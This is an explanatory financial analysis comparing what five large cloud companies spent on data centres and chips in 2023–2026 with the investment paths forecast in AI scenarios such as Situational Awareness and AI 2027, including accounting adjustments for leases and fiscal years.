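# Capital-spending forecasts in AI scenarios compared with what the large cloud companies spent, 2024–2026

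## Capital spending, scenarios and the five companies

Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers wrote detailed scenarios of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive, and some forecast how many billions of dollars a year would go to data centres and chips. Over the same years, a handful of American technology companies raised their spending on both to record levels. With most of 2026 now reported, readers can compare the forecasts with actual spending and see whether they were too high or too low. It is harder to know how much the accuracy of the spending forecasts bears on the rest of the scenarios.

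Capital spending is easier to check than most of what a scenario predicts. Whether an AI system does the work of a good programmer depends on the test and on who marks it, and AI laboratories keep much of what they do secret. The large companies are listed on the stock market, so they must publish results every quarter, and outside auditors examine the accounts for each full year. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta's capital expenditure for July to September 2026 was $34.91 billion. Estimates of computing capacity are much less precise. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the capacity Google's laboratory DeepMind used at the end of 2025 was between about 1.0 and 2.5 million top-end chips. An audit establishes what a company spent but not how much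 of it went on AI, and no auditor has yet signed off the accounts for the calendar year 2026.

### Capital expenditure and leases

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last, such as buildings, servers and chips. A company pays for such an asset at the start but deducts the cost from its profit over the years it expects to use it, through a yearly charge called depreciation. If a company buys a $30,000 server and expects to use it for six years, it spends $30,000 in cash in the first year, all of it counted as capex. Its profit falls by only $5,000 in each of the six years. A company can therefore report healthy profits while its cash is shrinking, so investors also watch free cash flow, which is the cash the business brings in minus capex.

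Six years is a realistic life for a server. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of what the big companies spend, quotes Alphabet telling investors that its servers and networking gear generally last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Amazon cut the useful life of a subset of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025 because AI was speeding up the pace of technology, according to the filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. On the $30,000 server, that change would raise the yearly charge to $6,000. Some critics think even five years is too long. Fortune (2026) reports Brightman's argument that AI hardware stops being worth running well before the companies have written it off. If Brightman is right, today's profits look better than they should. Capex is a more reliable figure than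 profit to compare with a forecast, because the server cost $30,000 however long it lasts.

A company's estimate of how long a building will last can change how it accounts for the lease. It can rent the building under an operating lease, which it records as a running cost, or a finance lease, which it records much like a purchase on credit. American rules require finance-lease treatment if the lease meets any of several tests, one of which is that it runs for most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years meets that test. If the company decides that such buildings last 25 years, the same lease covers only three-fifths of the building's life and may well fail the test.

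Microsoft made this change on its July 2026 earnings call, extending the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 (Microsoft, 2026). It counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases, so its expected capex for the calendar year fell to about $175 billion, from an earlier $190 billion according to CFO Dive. Its underlying plans had not changed.

Companies also count finance leases in different ways. Microsoft's capex for the quarter to June 2026 was $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, while the cash it paid for property and equipment was $35.8 billion. Microsoft subtracts only the cash figure from its operating cash flow of $55.4 billion, which leaves free cash flow of $19.6 billion. Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on finance leases during the quarter, and Amazon gives its spending plans as "cash CapEx". Any total for the group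 therefore combines slightly different measures.

### Guidance, consensus estimates and company calendars

Guidance, a company's public estimate of its coming spending, usually stands in for the actual figure until the year is over. It is often a range, and the company revises it each quarter. In Fitzgerald's table, Meta's range for 2026 began at $115–135 billion in January, rose to $130–145 billion by July and narrowed to $135–145 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure again in October, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Guidance is not binding. Oracle had guided to $50 billion for the year to May 2026 but spent $55.7 billion, The Next Web reported.

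A consensus estimate is the average of the forecasts that financial analysts publish for a company or a group of companies. It can differ widely from a company's own guidance. In April 2026 Microsoft guided to $190 billion for the year when analysts had expected $154.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Analysts then revise their forecasts, so the consensus tends to follow guidance with a short delay. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put the August consensus for the whole group at $794 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives consensus estimates to 2030. The most useful consensus for judging a scenario is the one that stood when the scenario came out. Agreeing with today's analysts is much weaker evidence of a scenario writer's skill than beating the analysts of two years ago, because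 today's analysts have already seen the results since then.

The companies' fiscal years also differ. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta end theirs in December. Microsoft's ends in June, so Microsoft (2025) reported July to September 2025 as the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Oracle's ends on 31 May, so its fiscal 2026 includes seven months of 2025. These differences matter because capex is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of these companies' capex at about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, capex for a fiscal year ending in June is roughly 23 per cent lower than for the calendar year with the same number (1 divided by the square root of 1.7 is about 0.77). Adding up quarters to match the calendar year removes the mismatch for Microsoft but only reduces it for Oracle, whose quarters end a month before the calendar ones.

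### The five companies and the laboratories that rent from them

The five companies are Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle, a database company that now rents out computing power on a large scale. People in the industry call them hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the word for exactly these five. Many published totals cover only "the four", which excludes Oracle.

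Epoch AI estimates that the five companies together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A newer Google chip that performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 units.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes three uses for this hardware, though their ranking is unknown. First, the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing to customers, which is also the main use of Oracle's AI chips. Second, the four larger companies supply their own AI laboratories. Third, they run AI in their existing products, most visibly in the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram or Facebook.

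The best-known AI laboratories mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller specialist called CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's cloud bill was reportedly $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. These sums are running costs for OpenAI and revenue for its suppliers, not capex, and adding them to the suppliers' capex would count the same machines twice.

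Suppose the owner of the $30,000 server rents it to a laboratory for $10,000 a year. This invented price has to cover electricity, the building, staff and a profit as well as the machine.

| | Owner's capex | Owner's yearly charge against profit | Laboratory's rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Six years together | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

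Capital spending is three times the rent in the first year but half the rent over the whole period, so a forecast of one cannot simply be used as a forecast of the other.

People often put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $100 million, roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for the months of training. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the relevant figure is the cost of building the cluster, the linked group of chips on which the training ran. He puts that at about $500 million. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, he argues, and a lab also needs it for experiments and failed runs.

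Some of Oracle's customers pay for the chips in advance, or buy them and supply them for Oracle to run, so the line between owner and customer is not always clear. Oracle (2026) put the hardware covered by such arrangements at $75 billion.

AI laboratories pay these bills partly out of revenue. The press usually quotes revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion in the spring of 2026 meant that it was selling about $2.5 billion a month, not that it had already earned $30 billion.

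AI laboratories account for only part of the demand for AI computing power. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of what was in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

The scenarios mostly refer to AI investment, meaning worldwide spending on chips, data centres and power for AI. The five companies' capex only partly overlaps with this, because it includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies, smaller cloud firms and most of Asia. Goldman Sachs estimates that the $794 billion consensus understates worldwide AI investment in 2026 by about $200 billion and overstates the American part by about the same amount.

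### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a concrete story of one possible future, with dated events in order. A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance that a company's capex next year will fall between $150 billion and $200 billion. Readers can score someone who makes many such forecasts, because about seven in ten of the 70 per cent claims should come true. A scenario usually gives a single figure for each year with no range, so readers can measure the error but have no stated threshold for counting the figure as wrong.

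Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. An author can regard the story as the best single guess and still expect some part of it to be wrong.

Writers differ in how firmly they stand behind their scenarios. The Brussels think tank CFG describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive", and Goldman Sachs offers its analysis of AI infrastructure costs as a way to explore assumptions and "not a forecast of future spending". *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is presented as its writers' "best guess". They made it as quantitative as they could because they found most claims about the future too vague. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger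 Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario. Even so, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the project describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere near a robust prediction.

In *Compute Forecast*, the computing supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) considers the chapters on how many chips the world will make and who will own them relatively informed and independent of the plot. He says the later chapters depend heavily on AI advancing as fast as it does in the scenario. The yearly totals for data-centre spending are in the chapter on chip production, so it is reasonable to hold *AI 2027* to its spending figures more strictly than to its account of what superhuman systems do with the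 machines.

A scenario's spending path is its series of yearly spending figures, whether stated or implied. One way to compare the path with events is a pace multiplier, which measures how fast actual spending moves along it. If spending reaches a given level after 12 months in the scenario, the multiplier is 1 when actual spending also takes 12 months and 0.5 when it takes 24.

Two of the forecasts give a year-by-year path for investment. *Situational Awareness* projects that worldwide AI investment will double every year until the end of the decade. *AI 2027* calculates its yearly totals from the number of chips that factories can produce. In early 2024, the press reported a third figure: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in fundraising talks for a project to build computing capacity that would cost up to $7 trillion. Other scenarios describe the machines but give no spending total,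 so readers have to infer it. In the same years, sceptics and the consensus of analysts expected spending to grow more slowly.

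## What the five companies spent, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent about $162 billion on capital expenditure in 2023, $262 billion in 2024 and $452 billion in 2025. If they keep to their guidance, the total for 2026 will be between $805 billion and $825 billion, about five times the 2023 total. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, for calendar years, and include finance leases where the companies disclose them.

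| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 | All of 2026, on guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 178 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 119 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 86 | 135–145 |
| **The four** | 154 | 251 | 416 | 515 | 720–740 |
| Oracle (years from December to November) | 8 | 11 | 35 | 64 (to August) | about 85 |
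| **The five** | 162 | 262 | 452 | 579 | 805–825 |

Some column totals are off by one because of rounding. The 2025 figures for the four come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review on the website where Fitzgerald also publishes his quarterly tallies. The review includes finance leases in the spending of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft; Alphabet does not use them. The figures for earlier years are calculated from the review's growth rates. For example, Microsoft spent $118 billion in 2025, 56 per cent more than in 2024, so it spent about $76 billion in 2024. That was 83 per cent more than in 2023, so it spent about $41 billion in 2023.

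These figures agree with company filings where the definitions match. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), an economics working paper, lists the relevant line from each company's annual cash-flow statement, and its totals for Alphabet and Meta are the same as those here to within rounding. The 2023 figure for Amazon comes from that paper and excludes leases. The amount left out is probably small, since leases added only about $3 billion to Amazon's total in 2025.

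For 2026, Fitzgerald gives nine-month totals for Alphabet, Meta and the four companies together. Amazon's $178 billion is the sum of its three quarters ($44.2 billion, about $54.7 billion and $78.7 billion), and Microsoft's $119 billion is the four-company total minus the other three. The least reliable number in the table is Oracle's for 2023, which is an average of its spending in two fiscal years ($8.7 billion and $6.9 billion), but even a large error in it would barely change the total.

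### Putting Microsoft and Oracle on the calendar year

Microsoft paid $64.6 billion for property and equipment in its fiscal year 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. In calendar 2025, which began six months later, it paid about $83 billion, nearly 30 per cent more. The calendar figure leaves out the roughly $31 billion it paid between July and December 2024 and adds the $19.4 billion and $29.9 billion it paid in the last two quarters of calendar 2025.

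That $83 billion is still $35 billion short of the $118 billion in the table. Finance leases account for about $29 billion of the difference, by Platformonomics' count. The other $6 billion or so is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose from $6.9 billion in June 2025 to $22.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter.

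Wachter and Wachter say Microsoft's cash-flow line includes finance leases paid in cash, so they treat it as the broadest of the five companies' measures, but Platformonomics complains that people who use this line forget the leases. Microsoft's results support Platformonomics. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft's capex exceeded the cash-flow line by about $5 billion, close to its $5.6 billion of finance leases, so the line seems to leave out nearly all of them.

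Oracle's figures are easier to convert to calendar years because it publishes a running total of its last four quarters. The closest match is the total to the end of November, which Oracle reported as $10.7 billion for 2024 and $35.5 billion for 2025. In its fiscal 2025, which ended in May, it spent only $21.2 billion.

For 2026, three of Oracle's four quarters are known. It spent $18.6 billion from December to February, $16.5 billion from March to May and, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, $28.45 billion from June to August. The fourth quarter, September to November, has to be estimated from the company's guidance. In June, Oracle told investors to expect capex of up to $95 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). In September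 the range was $90–95 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with analysts. Subtracting the $28.45 billion already spent leaves $21–22 billion for each of the three remaining quarters, which puts the 2026 total at about $85 billion. Oracle's quarterly spending is uneven, so this estimate could be off by several billion dollars.

Oracle also reports a "net cash outlay", which subtracts customers' prepayments for chips and some differences in the timing of payments from its capex. Its finance chief expected a net outlay of about $70 billion for fiscal 2027, with reported capex $20–25 billion higher, according to MarketBeat (2026). The table uses reported capex because the chips go into the data centre whoever pays for them.

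Neither measure includes chips that customers buy and hand to Oracle to run. Wachter and Wachter say that reported capex also leaves out prepaid chips, but Oracle's table subtracts $4.6 billion of prepayments from capex to reach the net figure, so capex must have included at least those prepayments. Wachter and Wachter estimate that all the computing equipment going into Oracle's data centres is worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex when building is at its fastest. The upper estimate would add a large sum to Oracle's total but only about a tenth to the five companies' combined total.

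### From a flat year to rapid growth

The spending boom did not begin as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment fell from $63.6 billion in 2022 to $52.7 billion in 2023, Meta also cut its spending, and Alphabet's hardly changed. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was the only one of the four to spend much more, increasing its capital spending by 45 per cent. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, which use fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle, the five companies' total fell from $155 billion to $150 billion. A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the recent trend in that total would therefore have predicted roughly flat spending.

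All five companies spent more in 2024 than in 2023, with Microsoft up 83 per cent, Alphabet 63 per cent and Meta 40 per cent. In 2025 Oracle more than tripled its spending, though from a much lower base, and growth at the other four ranged from 56 per cent at Microsoft to 84 per cent at Meta.

Growth then sped up during 2026. The four spent $128 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 65 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 they spent over $133 billion, up 72 per cent. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, which was 84 per cent more than a year earlier and equal to 84 per cent of their spending in all of 2024.

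Wachter and Wachter compare the five companies' capex with US GDP. It was 0.6 per cent of GDP in 2022 and 1.2 per cent in 2025, and they forecast 2.4 per cent for 2026. Spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, trucks and satellites.

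### How the guidance rose

In January 2025 Meta told investors that it would spend $60–65 billion that year, according to Platformonomics (2025). It spent $72.2 billion, 11 per cent more than the top of the range. Microsoft slowed data-centre construction in late 2024, gave up some planned leases and told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later.

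Oracle's guidance changed the most. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $35 billion in the year to May 2026, as Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* reported. In December it raised the figure to about $50 billion, and its shares fell 11 per cent the next day, according to Fortune (2025). It spent $55.7 billion, 59 per cent more than the September figure. Wachter and Wachter date the $50 billion target to September, which would make Oracle's guidance look much more accurate than it was, but both news reports from the time contradict that date.

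Guidance for 2026 followed a similar course, though it has since levelled off. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are from Fitzgerald.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| The four | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

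Part of the rise in the bottom row, from about $640 billion to $720–740 billion, corrects an estimate by Fitzgerald, who supplied his own figure for Microsoft because in January the company had given none for calendar 2026. The other three companies' guidance is a better measure of how plans changed. Their combined total rose from $490–520 billion to $550–570 billion, or by about 11 per cent at the midpoint. Some of that increase reflects higher component prices, which Meta gave as one of its reasons for raising its range by $10 billion in April.

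Microsoft's figure also understates how much its spending plans grew, because its July accounting change removed about $15 billion of leases from capex. Under the old accounting, the four companies' July guidance would have totaled about $735–760 billion.

Microsoft's latest figure of $170 billion covers calendar 2026, though there has been some doubt about this because the company plans by fiscal year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes a report that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, gave the figure for the calendar year on the October call. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September and expected to spend more than $50 billion from October to December. If the $170 billion were for the fiscal year to June 2027, less than $75 billion would be left for the following two quarters, and quarterly spending would have to drop by about 25% just as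 the company was short of capacity. For the calendar year, the $119 billion spent by September plus a little over $50 billion comes to almost exactly $170 billion.

### What is still an estimate for 2026

The five companies have reported about $579 billion of spending for 2026, or 71 per cent of the $815 billion midpoint of the range. The four companies other than Oracle have not yet reported their spending for October to December, and will probably do so in late January and early February 2027, as they did this year. The latest results from Oracle (2026) run to the end of August.

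To meet their guidance, the four companies need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third, but some would have to spend more than they did in the third quarter and others less. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion, up from $51.4 billion. Meta needs to spend $49–59 billion, up from $34.9 billion, an increase of at least 40 per cent.

Amazon, by contrast, has only about $42 billion left of its $220 billion guidance, after spending $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The remainder is this small at least partly because the guidance covers cash spending, while the quarterly figures include finance leases. If Amazon's fourth quarter matched its third, its total for the year with leases would be about $256 billion, and the total for the five companies would be $36 billion higher than in the table.

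Judging by the companies' recent record, their final spending could be above or below what they now plan. Meta spent about 11 per cent more in 2025 than it had said it would, and Oracle exceeded its already raised target by about the same percentage in fiscal 2026. Microsoft has just cut its figure by 3 per cent because suppliers were late. Late deliveries could also push some of Meta's or Alphabet's planned spending into 2027. An error of 5 per cent in either direction, or about $40 billion, would not be surprising.

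Forecasts made earlier in 2026 have already proved too low. In June, Wachter and Wachter forecast that the five companies would spend $755 billion that year, including $65 billion by Oracle. By the end of August, Oracle had already spent nearly $65 billion, with a quarter left.

### Why published totals for 2025 differ

All five companies have reported results for all of calendar 2025, but published totals still differ by tens of billions of dollars. American accounting rules require a cash-flow statement with a line for purchases of property and equipment, but they do not define "capital expenditure". Amazon's 2025 capex can therefore correctly be given as $128.3 billion after subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives, $131.8 billion before subtracting them, or $134.7 billion with finance leases.

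For the group as a whole, calendars and leases matter much more. It is possible to get from one of the lowest published totals to the one in the first table in a few steps:

| Change in what the total counts | Effect on the total | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's total: five companies, fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle | | $381 billion |
| Put Microsoft on the calendar year | +$19 billion | $400 billion |
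| Put Oracle on the year to November | +$14 billion | $414 billion |
| Add Microsoft's and Amazon's finance leases, and equipment Microsoft had received but not paid for | +$38 billion | $452 billion |
| Leave out Oracle | −$35 billion | $416 billion |

A total for the five that counts only some of the leases falls between $414 billion and $452 billion. Higher totals usually include more companies. MTN Consulting's *Hyperscale Market Tracker, 4Q25* puts 2025 capex at more than $500 billion, for a group with combined annualized revenue of over $3 trillion. Wachter and Wachter also list five smaller or private data-centre builders, including CoreWeave and xAI, that together spent about $41 billion in 2025.

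Mixing calendar and fiscal years can distort growth rates as well as totals. Wachter and Wachter write that capex will rise 98 per cent in 2026, but for Microsoft and Oracle they compare a calendar-year forecast with fiscal-year spending in 2025. Against a 2025 total of $414 billion, their forecast of $755 billion is a rise of 82 per cent.

Vanguard's series is convenient for judging the scenarios because it runs from 2020 to 2030, but Vanguard does not list the companies or say how it treats leases. In the series, spending rises from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion the following year and $416 billion the year after that, and the figure for 2026 is $777 billion. Vanguard's description of the chart calls the 2026 figure "actual", although the year is not over.

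Vanguard's figure of $416 billion for 2025 seems to cover the cash spending of all five companies, without Microsoft's leases. That spending was about $240 billion in 2024 and $414 billion in 2025, and it is within about $3 billion of Vanguard's figure for every year from 2022 to 2025. Platformonomics' total for four companies in 2025 is also $416 billion, but it includes Microsoft's leases and leaves out Oracle. The match is probably a coincidence, since Platformonomics' total for 2024 is $251 billion, $10 billion more than Vanguard's.

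The five-company totals with leases are the better series to compare with the scenarios, because each total can be traced to named companies and a chip on a finance lease does as much computing as one bought outright. The totals are $162 billion for 2023, $262 billion for 2024, $452 billion for 2025 and, provisionally, $805–825 billion for 2026. Microsoft's accounting change causes a small break in the series in 2026, so the totals slightly understate that year's growth.

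Vanguard's figures are 5 to 8 per cent lower in every year. A gap of that size should not decide whether a forecast was accurate, so a scenario that matches one series has done equally well against both.

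## Situational Awareness: AI investment doubling every year

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, when the latest full-year accounts showed the five companies' spending roughly flat. He forecast that the world would invest about $150 billion in AI in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. In the same chapter, he wrote that the total could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

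Aschenbrenner called the table a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation". He gave a range only for 2024 ($100–200 billion) and assigned no probabilities to any of the figures.

The spending forecast is part of a larger argument that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. More money buys bigger clusters, which train better models, and the revenue from those models pays for the next round. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the 165-page work useful but noted that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Axios also noted that Aschenbrenner had founded an AI investment firm and so was not a disinterested party.

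### The $150 billion starting point

Aschenbrenner estimated investment in 2024 in two ways, first from what Nvidia was selling and then from what the big technology companies were buying.

Nvidia's data-centre sales had risen within a year from an annual rate of about $14 billion to about $90 billion. Situational Awareness expected them to reach $25 billion a quarter soon, or $100 billion a year. Close to half the cost of a data centre is for things other than chips, such as the site, building, cooling and power, so total AI investment had to be well above Nvidia's sales. Those sales also exclude the AI chips that Google and others make themselves.

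*Situational Awareness* cites, in a footnote, an analysis of what a large cluster costs. Nvidia's H100 chips account for about 40 per cent of the total, and its networking equipment for another 13 per cent. Excluding financing, the chips account for about half, and Nvidia's combined share is a little over 60 per cent. The combined share is the right one to use here because Nvidia counts networking in its data-centre sales. Dividing $100 billion in sales by 53 to 60 per cent gives total spending of roughly $165–190 billion, which is in the upper half of the essay's range even before counting other companies' chips.

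Two things lower the estimate. Nvidia was about to reach the $100 billion rate, but its sales in early 2024 were lower. The analysis also measures the total cost of ownership, which normally includes running costs such as electricity. Chips would then be a larger share of capital spending alone, so the same chip sales would imply a smaller total. A central figure of $150 billion is reasonable, though the inputs could support anything from about $130 billion to $200 billion.

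Aschenbrenner guessed that capital spending in 2024 would be at least $50 billion each for Microsoft and Google, and at least $40 billion each for Meta and Amazon's cloud division, AWS. He attributed to AI only a $50–100 billion rise in their combined capital spending over the previous year, though he added that the companies were also cutting other projects to make room for AI. Smaller cloud companies, governments and firms such as Tesla, which he said was spending $10 billion on AI that year, would add to the total.

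His four minimums add up to $180 billion. The four companies spent about $154 billion in 2023, so a rise of $50–100 billion would have taken them to $204–254 billion. He must therefore have expected at least some of them to spend well over the minimum, although the comparison is inexact because Amazon's total includes warehouses and his figure for AWS does not. The estimates from the two sides of the market can be checked against each other but not added together, because Microsoft's purchases from Nvidia appear in both.

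Situational Awareness estimated that 5–10 million H100-equivalents would ship in 2024. Elsewhere in the chapter, it prices an H100 at about $25,000 and says chips are about half the cost of a cluster, which implies about $50,000 per installed chip. At that price, that many chips would cost $250–500 billion, well above its spending range for the year. Part of the explanation may be that many AI chips, especially those Google and Amazon design for themselves, cost less than an H100 for the same performance. The dollar figures are more reliable than the chip count because they are based on sales and capex.

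### Why doubling, and what the table implies

Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI investment would double every year is mostly a judgement. The computing power used to train the largest AI systems had grown about threefold a year for almost a decade, and he expected that to continue. He guessed that total investment would grow more slowly, "let's say 2x/year". He expected training computing power to grow faster than investment because the industry would consolidate around a few leading laboratories, and the largest cluster would take a growing share of the world's chips.

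The threefold growth, however, is in computing power rather than spending. Chips improve, so a cluster with three times the computing power costs less than three times as much. Aschenbrenner's figures for the cost of the largest cluster rise from about $500 million in 2022 to over $1 trillion in 2030, or about 2.6x a year. This rate is a better comparison for the 2x annual growth in total investment.

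*Situational Awareness* does not explain why it assumes growth of 2x a year rather than 1.5x or 2.5x, and the choice matters more in later years. Starting from $150 billion in 2024, growth of 1.5x a year gives about $340 billion in 2026 and $1.7 trillion in 2030. Growth of 2.5x gives about $940 billion in 2026 and an implausible $37 trillion in 2030. A reader could accept everything it says about 2024 and still think its 2030 figure is several times too high or too low.

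In the *Situational Awareness* table, investment rises from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026. That is about 83 per cent a year, slightly short of the doubling rule, which would have given $600 billion. After 2026, investment quadruples every two years, which matches the rule exactly. The slower start is probably due to rounding.

Aschenbrenner did not forecast 2025 directly, so there are two possible figures for that year. Growth of 1.83x from $150 billion gives $274 billion, and doubling gives $300 billion. The table below uses both methods to fill in the other missing years, in billions of dollars.

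| | Aschenbrenner's figures | Gaps filled at a constant growth rate | Strict doubling from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2025 | none | 274 | 300 |
| 2026 | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| 2027 | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 2029 | none | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| 2030 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,600 |

The middle column is the fairer version of the path in "Situational Awareness" because it keeps every published number. Averaging the 2024 and 2026 figures, which would give $325 billion for 2025, assumes that investment rises by the same dollar amount each year rather than doubling.

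The uncertainty about 2024 investment also affects the estimate for 2025. If investment rose from $100 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, the 2025 figure would be about $224 billion. If it started at $200 billion, the 2025 figure would be about $316 billion. The gap between $274 billion and $300 billion is small compared with the uncertainty that Aschenbrenner acknowledged at the outset.

*Situational Awareness* makes one forecast for 2025, in a footnote about Nvidia. Financial analysts expected the company's revenue to grow by 10–20 per cent that year, to $120–130 billion, but the footnote calls it obvious that revenue would be over $200 billion. The analysts' numbers imply revenue of about $109 billion in 2024, so the footnote's forecast amounts to growth of at least 84 per cent, which is compatible with either version of the path.

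### Why companies would pay

Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep spending as long as the last round of spending had paid off. He compared the $500 million cost of the GPT-4 cluster with Microsoft and OpenAI's AI revenue, which was reportedly billions of dollars a year. A cluster costing several billion would pay off if that revenue reached $10 billion a year. This test is generous because it compares a cluster's cost with revenue rather than profit. The companies also have to pay for the chips that serve customers, which he expected to outnumber those used for training.

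Situational Awareness cited reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, as evidence of revenue growth. It extended that trend until a large technology company was earning $100 billion a year from AI, around mid-2026. Two figures from one young company are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, which the paper itself called naive.

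He also tried to show that $100 billion was a conceivable sum. Microsoft had around 350 million paying Office subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, it would earn about $140 billion a year. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released the same day as the essays, the host Dwarkesh Patel objected that this was a lot to charge so many subscribers. Aschenbrenner replied that $100 a month is worth only a few hours of an office worker's time, and that AI would save that much unless it progressed very slowly.

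Aschenbrenner was less sure how quickly businesses would adopt AI. In *Situational Awareness*, he thought it plausible that revenue would lag for a while because companies have to rearrange their work to get much out of a chatbot. Revenue might then jump once AI systems could join a company much as a new employee does. Later in the interview with Patel, he went further and said he was overrating revenue because he assumed everyone would adopt the technology.

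Even if revenue were delayed, high spending could continue for some years on the expectation of it. Companies order chips long before the models trained on them earn anything, and Aschenbrenner expected investment to grow faster than revenue for as long as investors believed that the next round would pay off. He also foresaw a company selling several hundred billion dollars of bonds at once to fund its investment.

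Beyond $100 billion of revenue, the case in *Situational Awareness* depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Employers pay office workers tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so a system that could replace even a fraction of them would justify a trillion-dollar cluster. *Situational Awareness* also suggests that a government might pay for national security reasons if companies would not.

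### Whether the world could build it

Aschenbrenner thought that, for the largest clusters at least, electricity and land would be harder to find than money. He projected that AI would use power equal to 5 per cent of American electricity production in 2026, 20 per cent in 2028 and all of it in 2030, though some of the data centres would be abroad. American generation had grown by barely 5 per cent in the previous decade. He proposed using natural gas, and estimated that enough gas plants for a 100-gigawatt cluster, which would use more than a fifth of American electricity, would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster. He thought companies could build the plants in about two years if permits and their own climate commitments did not prevent it.

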